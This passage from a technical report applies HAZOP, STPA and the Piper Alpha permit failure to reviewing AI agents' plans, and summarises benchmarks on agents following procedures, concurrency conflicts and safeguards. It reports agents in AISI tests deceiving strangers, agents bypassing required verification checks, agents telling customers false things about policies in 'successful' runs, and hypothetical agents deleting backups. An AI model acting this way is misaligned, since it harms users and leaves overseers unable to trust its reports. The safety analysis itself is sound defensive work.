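An automatic filter might seem a way around the problem, if it could reject actions that have no place in the task. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, propose a definition that such a filter could use. An action counts as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining to complete the task:

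E[time remaining after the action] ≥ E[time remaining before it]

Both sides assume that the agent chooses its later actions as well as possible. The examples come from recovery after a cyberattack. Patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist brings recovery no closer, and shutting down an unrelated component delays it, so both count as hallucinations. The definition suits that setting, where a few minutes' delay can let malicious software spread.

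This test checks whether an action is useful, not whether it is safe. Suppose that the database move has 60 minutes left and the new server is short of space. The agent could wait 20 minutes for more storage, but instead it deletes the old backups, which leaves 40 minutes. Because the deletion reduces the remaining time, it is not a hallucination, even though the company may have lost its only means of recovery. An optional second backup that leaves the remaining time at 60 minutes is a hallucination, unless it prevents enough expected rework to reduce that time. AISI's agents were also trying to finish their task, and any of their actions that brought the solution closer would have passed the test.

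Hammar and colleagues' filter does not correct this by itself. The model proposes several actions and predicts the time remaining after each. If the predictions disagree too much, the system gets outside feedback before acting, for example by trying the action in a virtual copy of the network. Otherwise it takes the action with the shortest predicted time. If every proposal is to delete the backups and every prediction is 40 minutes, the predictions agree completely, so the consistency score is at its maximum of 1 and the system deletes the backups. Hammar and colleagues note that designers can add constraints, such as keeping a service available to its users. For the database move, somebody would have to know that a backup needs protecting and add the constraint "keep a usable backup".

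### Start from what must not happen

A reviewer can work backwards from the harm to actions that would cause it, as the nuclear agency's remark about consequences implies. The table shows this for the database move, and none of the actions it lists are in the plan.

| Harmful state | Actions that could produce it | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No usable copy of the data remains | Delete backups to make room; shorten the time for which the company keeps them | An account that cannot delete backups or change their settings |
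| Outsiders can read the data | Open the firewall; send sample records to an outside service for help with an error | Network rules that allow traffic only between the two servers |
| Another team's system stops working | Restart a shared server; take over its storage | An account with no access to other systems |

The middle column doesn't have to be complete, because one credible action is enough to justify a barrier. The barrier also stops actions that nobody thought of, which is the main advantage over listing extra tool calls. Harmful states also change less from one plan to the next than actions do, so a company can reuse most of the list.

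The search should include actions whose effects appear later. Boring and Joe cite an analysis of 270 human errors in significant events at US nuclear plants, in which latent errors, whose effects are delayed, were four times as common as those with immediate effects. For example, if an agent shortens the backup retention period on the day of the move, nobody may notice until the new server fails a week later.

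The list of harmful states can still have gaps. A list for AISI's tests that covered only AISI's own systems would not have helped, because the agents put strangers at risk without attacking those systems or trying to break out of their isolated environment.

### Permit only named effects

The alternative is to list what the agent may do and have software refuse everything else. For the database move, the agent may read the old database, write to the new server, switch writes on and off, change one setting in the application and, after seven days, delete one named database. This blocks extraneous actions without anyone having to imagine them first. The list could also become part of the review worksheet.

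Swain and Guttmann's draft supports this order of preference. They rank limits on human behaviour from most to least effective, with physical barriers at the top and limits that depend on training or custom near the bottom, and say that the less effective kinds are generally more common. AISI did not tell its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction, so it was in effect relying on training. AISI now plans finer control of network access, monitoring during each run, and limits that do not depend on the model's restraint.

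A permitted effect can be too broad. If a plan "may use the internet to download tools", an ordinary connection also lets it send messages out, so the permission has to name the sites and the direction of traffic. Permission to delete the old database also doesn't establish that the plan deletes it at the right time, so the reviewer still needs guide words for the planned steps.

Refusals can also delay legitimate repairs, because the agent has to stop and ask whenever it needs an effect that isn't on the list. If this happens several times a day, somebody will probably widen the permissions. A list of permitted effects therefore suits jobs like the database move, where the company knows in advance what has to change. An agent diagnosing an unfamiliar fault needs more freedom, so it is more practical to start from the harmful states, block anything that nobody could undo or that would reach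 outsiders, and let the agent try the rest.

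## Is the danger in the plan or in its execution?

A list of permitted effects can stop an agent from doing something outside its plan, but it doesn't help if the plan itself is wrong. If the plan says to delete a database that the company still needs, the deletion will be on the list and the software will allow it. Most procedural HAZOPs have a similar weakness, since the team assumes that the procedure is right and looks for harm only in departures from it.

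### Where the assumption bends

Procedural HAZOP assumes that the written procedure is safe when followed, because most guide words change a step that is already in the text. Correcting an inaccurate procedure first doesn't remove the problem, because a procedure can accurately describe what operators do and still be dangerous.

The guide word "missing" is the main exception. It leaves the team with no written step to change, so they have to rely on their knowledge of the plant. In the catalyst feeder study, the team found the missing drain-valve step because people in the room knew what an open drain valve could do.

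The ordinary guide phrases can also reveal a flaw in the procedure itself. The refinery procedure for a cooling water failure said to close the valves before stopping the pump, and the team recorded this as "performed wrong". The team could record it that way because it judged the step by its intention rather than its wording.

The method is much weaker when the intention itself is wrong. Suppose the old customer database also keeps a history of every change, which the company has to retain for its auditors, and the plan moves only the current records. The intention of step 7 is to delete the old database. An agent that deletes the right database on the right day achieves this intention, but the company loses the change history.

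### Four combinations of plan and execution

| | The person or agent follows the plan | The person or agent departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound plan** | Executed well: the agent moves the database and nothing is lost | Executed badly: the agent switches the application over without comparing the copy with the original |
| **Flawed plan** | Executed faithfully: the agent deletes the old database on schedule, along with the change history | Rescued: refinery operators stop the pump before closing the valves, against the written order |

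In James Reason's terms, a flawed plan is a mistake, while bad execution of a sound plan is usually a slip, a lapse or a violation.

A rescue also hides the flaw, because nothing breaks and nobody has a reason to correct the procedure.

The table leaves out that departing from a flawed plan can also make things worse. For example, the Bayer operators bypassed the temperature interlock to work around a requirement that, in their experience, the heater could not meet.

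### What each guide word can find

The table below uses Bridges and Clark's guide words and three of the phrases that Rausand adapted from Kirwan. It has no column for a sound plan executed well, because reviewers would have nothing to find in that case.

| Guide word | Sound plan executed badly | Flawed plan executed faithfully | Flawed plan rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip, part of | Finds an action left out | Only if leaving the action out proves safer | An operator leaves out a harmful action |
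| More, less | Finds a wrong amount or speed | Only if another amount proves safer | An operator uses a safer amount |
| Out of sequence | Finds a step done too early | Only if another order proves safer | An operator restores a safe order |
| As well as | Finds an extra action, if the team can think of it | Only if the extra action proves to be a needed precaution | An operator adds a precaution |
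| Other than, reverse | Finds a wrong object or direction | Only if the text names the wrong one | An operator uses the right one anyway |
| Missing | No | Finds a step that the text lacks | Explains why operators add an unwritten step |
| Unclear, step in wrong place, incorrect information | Finds faults in the text that could cause an error | Finds such faults directly | Explains why operators ignore the text |

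The ordinary guide words can therefore reveal a flawed plan, but only if the team pays attention to harmless deviations. Suppose a team applies "out of sequence" to stopping the refinery pump and finds that stopping it early is harmless. It would normally dismiss the deviation and, if it records by exception, write nothing down. But a deviation that works better than the written step is evidence that the step is wrong. The team could catch this by asking whether a harmless deviation works better before dismissing it.

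### A reference outside the plan

Answering that question still requires someone to know what "better" means. A plan can be complete and consistent and still be wrong, so a reviewer needs something outside the plan to compare it with.

The user's goal is one such reference. A reviewer would find the problem with the change history by asking what the company has to keep after the move, but not by rereading the seven steps.

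The danger can also depend on the state of the system. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of tasks built from written manuals, including a player's guide to being a doctor in a video game. In one task, the user asks the agent to give a patient eye drops for an irritation. The agent has to inspect the patient first, and the inspection shows a faint glow, which the manual lists as a sign of radiation poisoning. An agent that only does what the user asked will give the wrong treatment.

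A reviewer can also check a plan against a set of constraints. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in this way. Before booking a driving test, for example, an agent must verify that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. Each condition was true in some cases and false in others, so the agent sometimes had to refuse. When a condition is false, the user's request is a flawed plan, and the agent can find the flaw by checking the constraint, even if it doesn't know why the user wants to take the driving test.

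The reference needs to be independent of the plan. If an agent has misunderstood the task and writes both the plan and a summary of the user's goal, the two will probably agree. Anand and colleagues had GPT-5.4 separately describe the same part of a manual in two ways, once as a list of checks that a run must pass and once as a model of which actions are allowed in which state. Software then searched for sequences of actions on which the two descriptions conflicted. Only 285 of the 703 generated tasks remained after up to five rounds of repair and a final inspection by people. The comparison can't detect an error that appears in both descriptions. The researchers found no such case among the tasks that passed, but a fault in the manual would probably carry over into both.

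A reference can also be wrong. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, and found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways of helping the customer. When a plan conflicts with its reference, someone still has to find out which one is wrong.

### How well do agents follow a procedure?

A researcher who gives agents a written procedure can judge their actions against it. Several benchmarks do this, and early scores were low. In AgentOrca, a run passed only if the agent broke no constraint, made the required checks and left the database in the correct state. Seven models passed between 31% and 69% of 663 tasks in five domains. The reasoning model o1 passed 92% in healthcare, the only domain where it was tested. Pass rates fell when constraints were more complex or users urged the agent to ignore them.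 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell as low as 25% in healthcare.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on standard operating procedures (SOPs) for jobs such as classifying dangerous goods. Across 1,811 tasks in ten domains, two common agent designs succeeded 27% and 48% of the time on average. The better design later scored as high as 72% with Claude 4 Opus and 63% with the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but the benchmark has grown since 2025, so the gain is approximate. The scores measure whether the agent produced the right result, so an agent that guesses correctly gets full credit.

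Studies that examine the steps disagree about what usually goes wrong. Anand and colleagues ran six smaller or cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, five times on each of the 285 tasks. Of the 10,895 checks that failed, 76% failed because the agent never made a required tool call, 20% because it made a forbidden one, and only 2% because it made the right calls in the wrong order. The skipped calls were mostly lookups. In one task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order. The strongest model looked up six things, found that the order could no longer be changed, and didn't try to change it. Two weaker models read the order and immediately tried to change it in all five attempts.

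By contrast, Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, found that order was the biggest problem. They tested seven models on procedures that required 2 to 50 calls to artificial tools, which had names like "tool A" and did simple arithmetic. Of six groups of checks, every model did worst on those for the order of the whole sequence, with pass rates from 11% to 69%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the order checks.

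Part of the conflict probably comes from definitions. If a rule says "look up the item before changing the order" and the agent never looks it up, MANTRA counts that as a missing call, not an ordering error. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many of their ordering failures came from agents that ran successive calls in parallel or skipped a lookup altogether. Their procedures could also be much longer, which leaves more room for ordering errors. Both results are consistent with agents acting before they have the information they need. This is worrying for a review that follows Bridges and Clark's rule on verification steps, because it relies on checks that these agents often skip.

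### Success by improper means

An agent can also finish a task correctly while breaking the rules. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, four times each. In 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, the agent broke at least one rule. When the researchers stopped counting those runs as successes, GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral's fell from 68% to 16%.

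The violations counted in up to 78% of successful runs include telling a customer something false about a policy or a price and failing to answer a question, so these figures are not rates of forbidden actions. In the airline tasks, actions that broke a policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. A false statement can also do harm, for example if a customer gives up a refund because of it, but a review of tool calls would not find it.

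GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. The researchers checked all 131 successful airline runs that it had flagged for violations and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This suggests that most of the violations GPT-5 reported were real, but it doesn't measure how many GPT-5 missed.

### Giving the agent one step at a time

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested a remedy for skipped steps. They rewrote procedures from SOP-Bench to name the exact tool for each step and state what the agent must do. The agent either received the whole procedure at the start or got one step at a time from a server, which released the next step only after the agent had reported the result. They ran 15,475 trials across four models and 13 domains.

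The most striking result came from a domain where the agent vets business customers. When the agent was given the whole procedure at once, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, were shortcuts, meaning that the agent had largely bypassed the prescribed checks. When it was given one step at a time, the share fell to 0% to 8%. Each model attempted 90 tasks in each condition.

| Model | Whole procedure: correct answers | Of these, shortcuts | One step at a time: correct answers | Of these, shortcuts |
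|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |
| Total | 259 | 112 | 178 | 3 |

The remedy removed 109 correct answers reached by shortcuts but added only 28 that followed the procedure, so the total fell by 81. That would be a loss for a company that cares only about the answers, but a company that has to show a regulator that it vetted each customer would have 28 more usable results.

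The paper describes shortcuts as answers reached without calling any of the prescribed verification tools, but it counts an answer as a shortcut if the agent called fewer than half of the expected tools. If a task needs eight checks, an agent that makes three counts as taking a shortcut, and one that makes four counts as following the procedure. The 31% to 49% may therefore include some agents that made a few checks, and the 0% to 8% may leave out agents that skipped up to half of them.

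A single missing check can be enough to cause harm. Across 12 domains, step-by-step delivery raised the share of runs in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools for every model, from 76–95% to 95–99%. But when Schabert and Peters counted only runs in which the agent called every expected tool, the share fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They warn that the benchmark doesn't define exactly which tools each task needs, so neither change is certain. Their results show that step-by-step delivery nearly stops agents from abandoning the procedure, but not that it stops them from missing one step.

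The remedy also costs 2.1 to 2.9 times as much to run, and an agent that can't see later steps does worse on some procedures with many branches. In video classification, the share of tasks in which the agent both followed the procedure and answered correctly fell by about 22 percentage points on average.

In a separate comparison, rewriting the procedures more clearly raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 61% to 83%, but the share of its correct answers that relied on shortcuts also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. With the decision rules spelled out, the model could apparently work out more answers without using the tools.

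### Faithful execution of a faulty procedure

Schabert and Peters left out a fourteenth domain, warehouse package inspection, because one of its tools was broken. The tool was supposed to report whether a barcode matched, but its result depended on whether the purchase order number was even. Its results contradicted the benchmark's recorded answers in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 59%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when given one step at a time and 57% when given the whole procedure. The second score was higher because the model ignored the tool and read the match from the input data.

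The plan was flawed, and the model avoided the flaw by departing from the plan, although nothing suggests that the model noticed the problem. It relied on the input instead of the prescribed tool, the same kind of shortcut that counted as a failure in vetting customers. An evaluator must know whether the tool works to tell whether such a shortcut corrects a flawed plan or violates a sound one.

A customer service procedure had steps in the wrong order, much like the refinery's, so the agent reached the rule for escalating a case before the rule for recognising that the case was already resolved. In pilot runs, agents that received one step at a time scored 14 points lower than agents that could see the whole text. After an AI system used the step-by-step records to reverse the order, the gap shrank to 4 points. Agents with the whole text had apparently been compensating for much of the wrong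 order.

Step-by-step delivery therefore helps when the plan is sound but can do harm when it is flawed, because the agent has less chance to notice a problem and work around it. Schabert and Peters acknowledge that a badly specified procedure leads to consistent but wrong execution, and Elkoussy and Perez warn that perfect compliance does not make a harmful procedure safe. The more reliably an agent follows its plan, the more important it is that somebody has reviewed the plan.

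### How often do agents write flawed plans?

These studies document bad execution much better than bad planning. The benchmarks cover thousands of runs, and software can count many of the skipped steps. None of them tested the most capable models of autumn 2026, so the failure rates may be out of date, but the kinds of failure are clear. The studies give no comparable figure for flawed plans, because the agents received procedures that somebody else had prepared.

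The evidence on planning is mostly incidental. Nandi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft SOP-Bench's procedures and tools, which people then checked, so the broken barcode tool may be a model's error that human reviewers missed. Schabert and Peters had to correct errors in procedures from four domains, including faulty branching. But they had rewritten the procedures before correcting them, and they don't say which faults were in the originals. They also describe the originals as written by human experts, which conflicts with the 2025 account that Claude drafted them.

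The tasks MANTRA discarded show that two descriptions of one manual by the same model often conflict, but neither description was a plan for doing a job. Elkoussy and Perez cite *TravelPlanner*, a 2024 benchmark in which agents plan trips, for failures such as endless loops and early false assumptions that the agent never corrects. The loops could be execution failures, and the false assumptions could ruin a plan before anyone acts on it.

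The imbalance exists partly because plans are much harder to score. A researcher can measure execution just by comparing the log with the procedure, but measuring planning requires establishing what the user needed, what state the system was in and which constraints applied. The lack of a failure rate for planning is therefore no reason to think that agents' plans are safe.

A simulated system, where nothing real can break, allows a direct comparison of harm from plans and harm from their execution. Agents would write plans for a set of tasks, and ordinary software would carry out each plan exactly as written, so any harm would come from the plan. The agents would then carry out the same plans themselves. Any new harm would suggest bad execution. If harm disappeared, that would suggest the agent had corrected for a flaw in the plan while carrying it out. The test would work only for plans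 precise enough for software to execute, which rules out steps such as "compare copy and original".

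## What goes wrong with timing and with tasks that run at once?

An agent can carry out every step of a sound plan and still cause harm because it acts at the wrong time or because another task changes the system between two of its steps. "Timing" covers four different faults, and a guide word that reveals one may miss the others.

| Fault | Plant example | Database example | Guide words |
|---|---|---|---|
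| Wrong order | Operators let in liquid refrigerant before they pressurise the system | The agent resumes writes before it points the application at the new server | Out of sequence; before, after |
| Wrong moment | Operators pressurise a gas drier that is still hot | The agent stops writes at the busiest time of day | Early, late |
| Wrong duration or rate | Operators heat a reactor too fast | The agent leaves writes off for three hours | More, less; faster, slower |
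| Conflict between tasks | Operators restart a pump while its relief valve is in the workshop | Another agent's clean-up job deletes the new database | None of these |

"Faster" and "slower" come from Rausand, who lists them among the additional guide words for HAZOP.

### Order, moment and rate

The first three plant examples come from the Saudi hazard studies that Bridges and Bridges describe. At the ethylene plant, letting in liquid refrigerant too soon could make the steel brittle, because the liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. Before the liquid went in, one refrigeration system needed vapour at 2.5 bar above atmospheric pressure and the other needed 12 bar.

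An operator who opens the liquid valve before the vapour valve puts the steel at risk by doing the steps in the wrong order. The steel is also at risk if the operator opens the vapour valve first but lets in the liquid at the wrong moment, at 5 bar instead of 12. A reviewer would find only the first error in a log that records just the order of the steps.

At the olefins plant, the shell of a gas drier could fail if operators brought it up to pressure before it had cooled. The team recommended an automatic sequence that nobody could bypass, with both a timer and a temperature check. The temperature check matters more, because a timer shows only that time has passed, and the shell could still be hot. The seven-day wait in the database plan has the same weakness.

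The ethylene plant's acetylene reactors had to warm up by only 1°C every five minutes, so a rise of 60°C would take five hours. Control room operators changed the set point by hand while watching for temperature spikes. Heating too fast could start a runaway reaction, and the team found no adequate safeguard against one. Each set point change could be the right action in the right order even when the reactors were heating too fast, so a team would find this hazard only if it applied "more" to the speed of heating as well as the amount.

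### Two jobs on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started fires that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry. Sylvester-Evans (1990), whose firm had investigated the possible causes of the disaster for the inquiry, summarised the evidence in *Background* shortly before Cullen reported.

Two pumps, A and B, could inject condensate (light liquid hydrocarbons) into the platform's export pipeline. That morning, staff took out a permit to work on pump A (a written authorisation for maintenance). Since the pump would be out of service anyway, they also removed its pressure relief valve for testing, under a separate permit. The control room normally filed permits by location, and the valve was on the level above the pump, so the two permits would have gone into different pigeonholes.

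The valve passed its test, but the shift ended before anyone could refit it. The supervisor suspended the job and returned the permit to the control room without telling the operations staff, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*. A metal plate called a blind flange almost certainly covered the open pipe, but nobody had tested it for leaks, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Loss Prevention Bulletin*.

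At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped. A production supervisor collected the permit for pump A and signed it off so the pump could go back into service, and the maintenance supervisor signed it too. The explosion came about 15 minutes later. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that the inquiry concluded the most likely cause was a leak of as little as 30 kg of condensate through the flange. The evidence is indirect, because little of the equipment remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived.

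Each job was acceptable alone, because removing the valve was safe as long as pump A stayed off, and restarting pump A was safe as long as the valve was in place. A team studying the valve job might well have asked what would happen if the valve was still off at the end of the shift, and would probably have listed the isolated pump as the safeguard. But the isolation belonged to the other permit, and the supervisors could end it without seeing the valve's paperwork. A team studying the pump job would have had no step about the valve to review.

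### Counting the orders

Two sequences of *m* and *n* steps can run side by side in this many orders, if each keeps its own steps in order:

(*m* + *n*)! ÷ (*m*! × *n*!)

The formula counts the ways to choose which *m* of the *m* + *n* places go to the first sequence. The steps of a seven-step plan and a three-step job that run at once can occur in 10! ÷ (7! × 3!) = 120 orders. For three five-step plans, there are 15! ÷ (5! × 5! × 5!) = 756,756 orders.

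Suppose a second agent is freeing up storage while the first moves the customer database. The second agent's job has three steps: (a) list the databases that no application uses, (b) ask a manager to approve the list, and (c) delete the listed databases. The following order of the two agents' steps destroys live data.

| Who acts | What happens | Database in use |
|---|---|---|
| Move agent | Does steps 1 to 3 and finishes copying the data to the new server | Old |
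| Clean-up agent | Does step a and correctly lists the new database as unused | Old |
| Move agent | Does steps 4 to 6: compares the data, switches the application over and resumes writes | New |
| Manager | Approves the list, as step b requires | New |
| Clean-up agent | Does step c and deletes the new database | None |

If each step happens in an instant, 16 of the 120 possible orders end with the clean-up agent deleting the live database. In another nine it deletes the copy before writes resume, and in four it deletes the old database before the seven days are up. The other 91 do no harm. Some orders are much more likely than others, because copying may take hours and the wait before step 7 lasts a week, so the chance of losing live data is not necessarily 16 in 120. But a company could easily run both jobs together several times without trouble and conclude that they were compatible.

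A reviewer who works through either plan step by step has no worksheet row for this hazard. "Skip" and "out of sequence" describe changes to the steps of one plan, and even "as well as" covers only extra actions by the same agent. Both agents followed their plans exactly, so a reviewer who compared each log with its plan would also find nothing wrong.

### Between the check and the action

The clean-up agent checked that nobody was using the database, but someone was using it by the time the agent acted. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Waiting for approval is meant to make the job safer, but it lengthens the gap between check and action, as does the agent's own reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a language model may take seconds or minutes to reason between actions that take milliseconds.

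Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. Other pages moved or covered a button, or let a one-time password expire. Every agent failed on at least one of these three kinds of change. Agents that identified a button by its place in the page's code often coped when it moved, while agents that clicked on screen coordinates did not. Neither design helps with the ticket, because the agent clicks the correct button after the price has changed.

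The artificial pages changed at moments chosen to expose the weakness, so the results show that it is common but not how often it causes trouble in ordinary use. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messages and office work, and judged that 56 contained a possible gap, in which one tool call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. That count doesn't show how often the gaps cause failures either. The evidence is also thin, as a survey of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only these two papers on the problem.

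### Agents that share a system

Several agents working in parallel can invalidate one another's checks. The simplest case is a lost update, which *S-Bus* (2026) defines formally. Two agents read the same version of a file, both change it, and the second to save overwrites the first agent's work without detecting the conflict.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler conflict, observed on a live server cluster. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of these services that would later receive a small share of live traffic. Agent A listed the services before the trial copy existed, and agent B read the service's version number before agent A had repaired the service. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was left running the bad version.

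The two agents never changed the same object, so forbidding them to edit each other's files would not have prevented the conflict, which arose from what they read. If either agent had finished before the other started, the trial copy would have ended up on the good version. This suggests testing any pair of jobs by checking that running them together gives the same result as running them one after the other in at least one order. Database engineers call this property serialisability.

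Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of the runs ended correctly. This figure shows how badly agents handle conflicts, but ordinary pairs of tasks would conflict less often.

Conflicts can cancel out the benefit of using several agents. In results that Yang and colleagues cite, coding agents that shared one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly below a single agent's 57.2%. When each had its own copy of the files and the system checked the changes before combining them, they scored 63.3%. Yang and colleagues also argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really conflicts of this kind. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they based it on relabelling categories from other studies and didn't test the causes.

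### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to write the condition beside the action and test it again immediately before acting. The clean-up agent's third step would become "delete each database on the list that no application is using now". Jiang and colleagues built a version of this for browsers that monitors the page while the agent chooses its next action, then stops the action and alerts the user if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the gap between checking and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second and adds little running time. The main drawback is probably interruptions, since a page that keeps updating could stop the agent repeatedly.

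Combining the check and the action in a single tool leaves even less time for something to change between them. When Lilienthal and Hong did this for messaging tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But the agent can no longer consider the result of the check before acting, so someone has to build the right condition into the tool. With this and two other defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%.

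A lock keeps other tasks away from a resource until its holder has finished. If the valve job on Piper Alpha had put its own lock on pump A's power supply, the supervisors could not have restarted the pump by signing off the other permit. Locks can cause long delays for agents because an agent may hold one through minutes of reasoning. Two agents can also deadlock, each waiting for something the other has locked. Lyu and colleagues compared locks with two alternatives on their conflicting tasks. In the first, an agent starts again if another agent has changed something it relied on. In the second, their own system, the software tells the agent what has changed and the agent repairs only the affected part of its work. Speed and tokens (the units of text a model processes) are reported relative to running the agents one after the other.

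| Method | Speed | Tokens | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | 87% of runs ended wrongly |
| Locks | 1.04 times | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Start again after a conflict | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per run |
| Tell the agent what changed | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | The agent misjudged the change in 5 of 100 runs |

Locks and restarts save almost no time on tasks that conflict this much, so running the jobs one after another is simpler and about as fast. The fourth method is the most efficient, but a 5% error rate is too high for a step that nobody can undo. The agents ran on an inexpensive model, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes.

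Another remedy is to group steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. The agent has to prepare a way to undo each step in advance. Before deleting a database, for example, Lyu and colleagues' system would save the database's structure and contents, which takes time and storage. Nobody can undo a payment or an email to an outsider, so the system delays such actions until every agent ahead in an agreed order has finished. An undo can also become unsafe. For example, pointing the application back at the old server is no longer safe once customers have added records to the new one.

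These remedies are easier to apply if the reviewer knows which steps can conflict. Three five-step plans can run in 756,756 different orders, too many to read, but they contain only 75 pairs of steps from different plans. The reviewer can drop pairs whose steps have no object in common, and pairs whose steps only read the objects they share. For the database move and the clean-up job, this leaves at most ten of the 21 pairs. The listing step can conflict only with steps 3, 5 and 7, which change what belongs on the list. A reviewer who asks what happens if step 5 comes just after the list is made will find that the live database gets deleted.

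It is hard to know what each step touches, because agents read widely. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, which infers what agents have read from their web traffic, could not detect 74% of the reads in one set of coding tasks. Judging pairs by the type of tool is not enough either. Lilienthal and Hong had GPT-4o label risky pairs from the tools' descriptions, and the resulting monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The labels did not reflect what the user had asked for or what the agent planned to do.

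"The same object" also has to include whatever an action depends on. Pump A and its relief valve were separate pieces of equipment, but the pump was safe to run only with the valve in place. According to Sylvester-Evans, staff normally filed active permits by location and suspended permits in the Safety Office by contractor, so neither system grouped permits by the equipment a job affected. If the pump's permit had mentioned the valve job, the supervisor who collected that permit would have had a reason to check the valve.

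## How do unsafe control actions in STPA compare with guide words?

On Piper Alpha, a team applying guide words to the relief valve job would have had no entry for the command "start pump A", because no step of that job included it. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst instead lists the commands that people and software can give and asks in what circumstances each would lead to harm.

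Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, treat safety as a problem of control, because accidents can happen when no component has failed. In one of their examples, car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because rental cars would not start. Every device had worked as designed, but the ferry's movement triggered an anti-theft device that the rental company had fitted to disable a car if it moved with the engine off.

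### From losses to loss scenarios

The analyst and the people affected first agree on which losses to prevent, such as deaths, damage or a leak of private data. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard but the wind direction is not, because engineers can't control the wind. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards. For the database move, one hazard is that no usable copy of the current data remains.

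The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. It doesn't assume that anyone obeys the commands. Each controller also has a process model, which is its beliefs about the thing it controls. Drawing the diagram may be enough to reveal a problem. The agent moving the database and the agent freeing up storage would appear as two controllers of the same databases, with no communication between them.

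The analyst then takes each command and looks for unsafe control actions, of which there are four types:

1. The controller does not provide the command, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller provides the command, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller provides a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops a continuous command too soon or applies it for too long.

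A well-formed statement of an unsafe control action has five parts. The aircraft example below comes from the handbook.

| Part | Aircraft brakes | Clean-up job |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The automatic brake controller | The clean-up agent |
| Type | provides | provides |
| Control action | the brake command | the delete command |
| Context | during a normal takeoff | while an application is using the database |
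| Hazard | The aircraft slows down after the point at which it should commit to taking off | No usable copy of the current data remains |

The context has to be the real state of the system, not what the controller believes. "While the agent thinks the database is unused" would be a cause, and the analyst identifies causes in the final step. This separation is close to Hollnagel's distinction between phenotype and genotype. The analyst can also invert the statement to get a constraint, here that the clean-up agent must not delete a database while an application is using it.

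At this stage the analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists. Under this rule, the Bayer team that stopped at the interlock would have had to ask why an operator might open the feed valve too early.

The analyst addresses that question in the last step, by writing loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command: it has failed, its decision rule is flawed, another controller has given it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. Others explain why a correct command might not take effect. As an example of a wrong process model, an aircraft's wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The brake controller may then register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake. The clean-up agent's process model was also wrong. It was out of date because the agent received no notice that the application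 had switched databases after the agent made its list.

Writing scenarios is the least formal part of the method. Thomas (2023), the handbook's co-author, has since proposed a stricter structure for them, partly to make the analysis depend less on who does it.

### Eight guide words, four types

The table below matches the guide words from Bridges and Clark to the four types of unsafe control action. The match is approximate because a guide word changes a written step, while a type describes a command.

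| Guide word | Type of unsafe control action | Example from the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Not provided | The plan has no step for backing up the new database, so the agent deletes the old one without making a backup |
| Skip | Not provided | The agent does not stop writes before copying |
| Part of | Provided, but incomplete | The agent points the application's reads at the new server and leaves its writes on the old one |
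| More | Provided, but excessive; or applied too long | The agent copies so fast that it overloads the old server |
| Less | Provided, but insufficient; or stopped too soon | The agent stops copying before every record has reached the new server |
| Out of sequence | Too early or in the wrong order | The agent resumes writes before it points the application at the new server |
| As well as | Provided | The agent also deletes old backups to make room |
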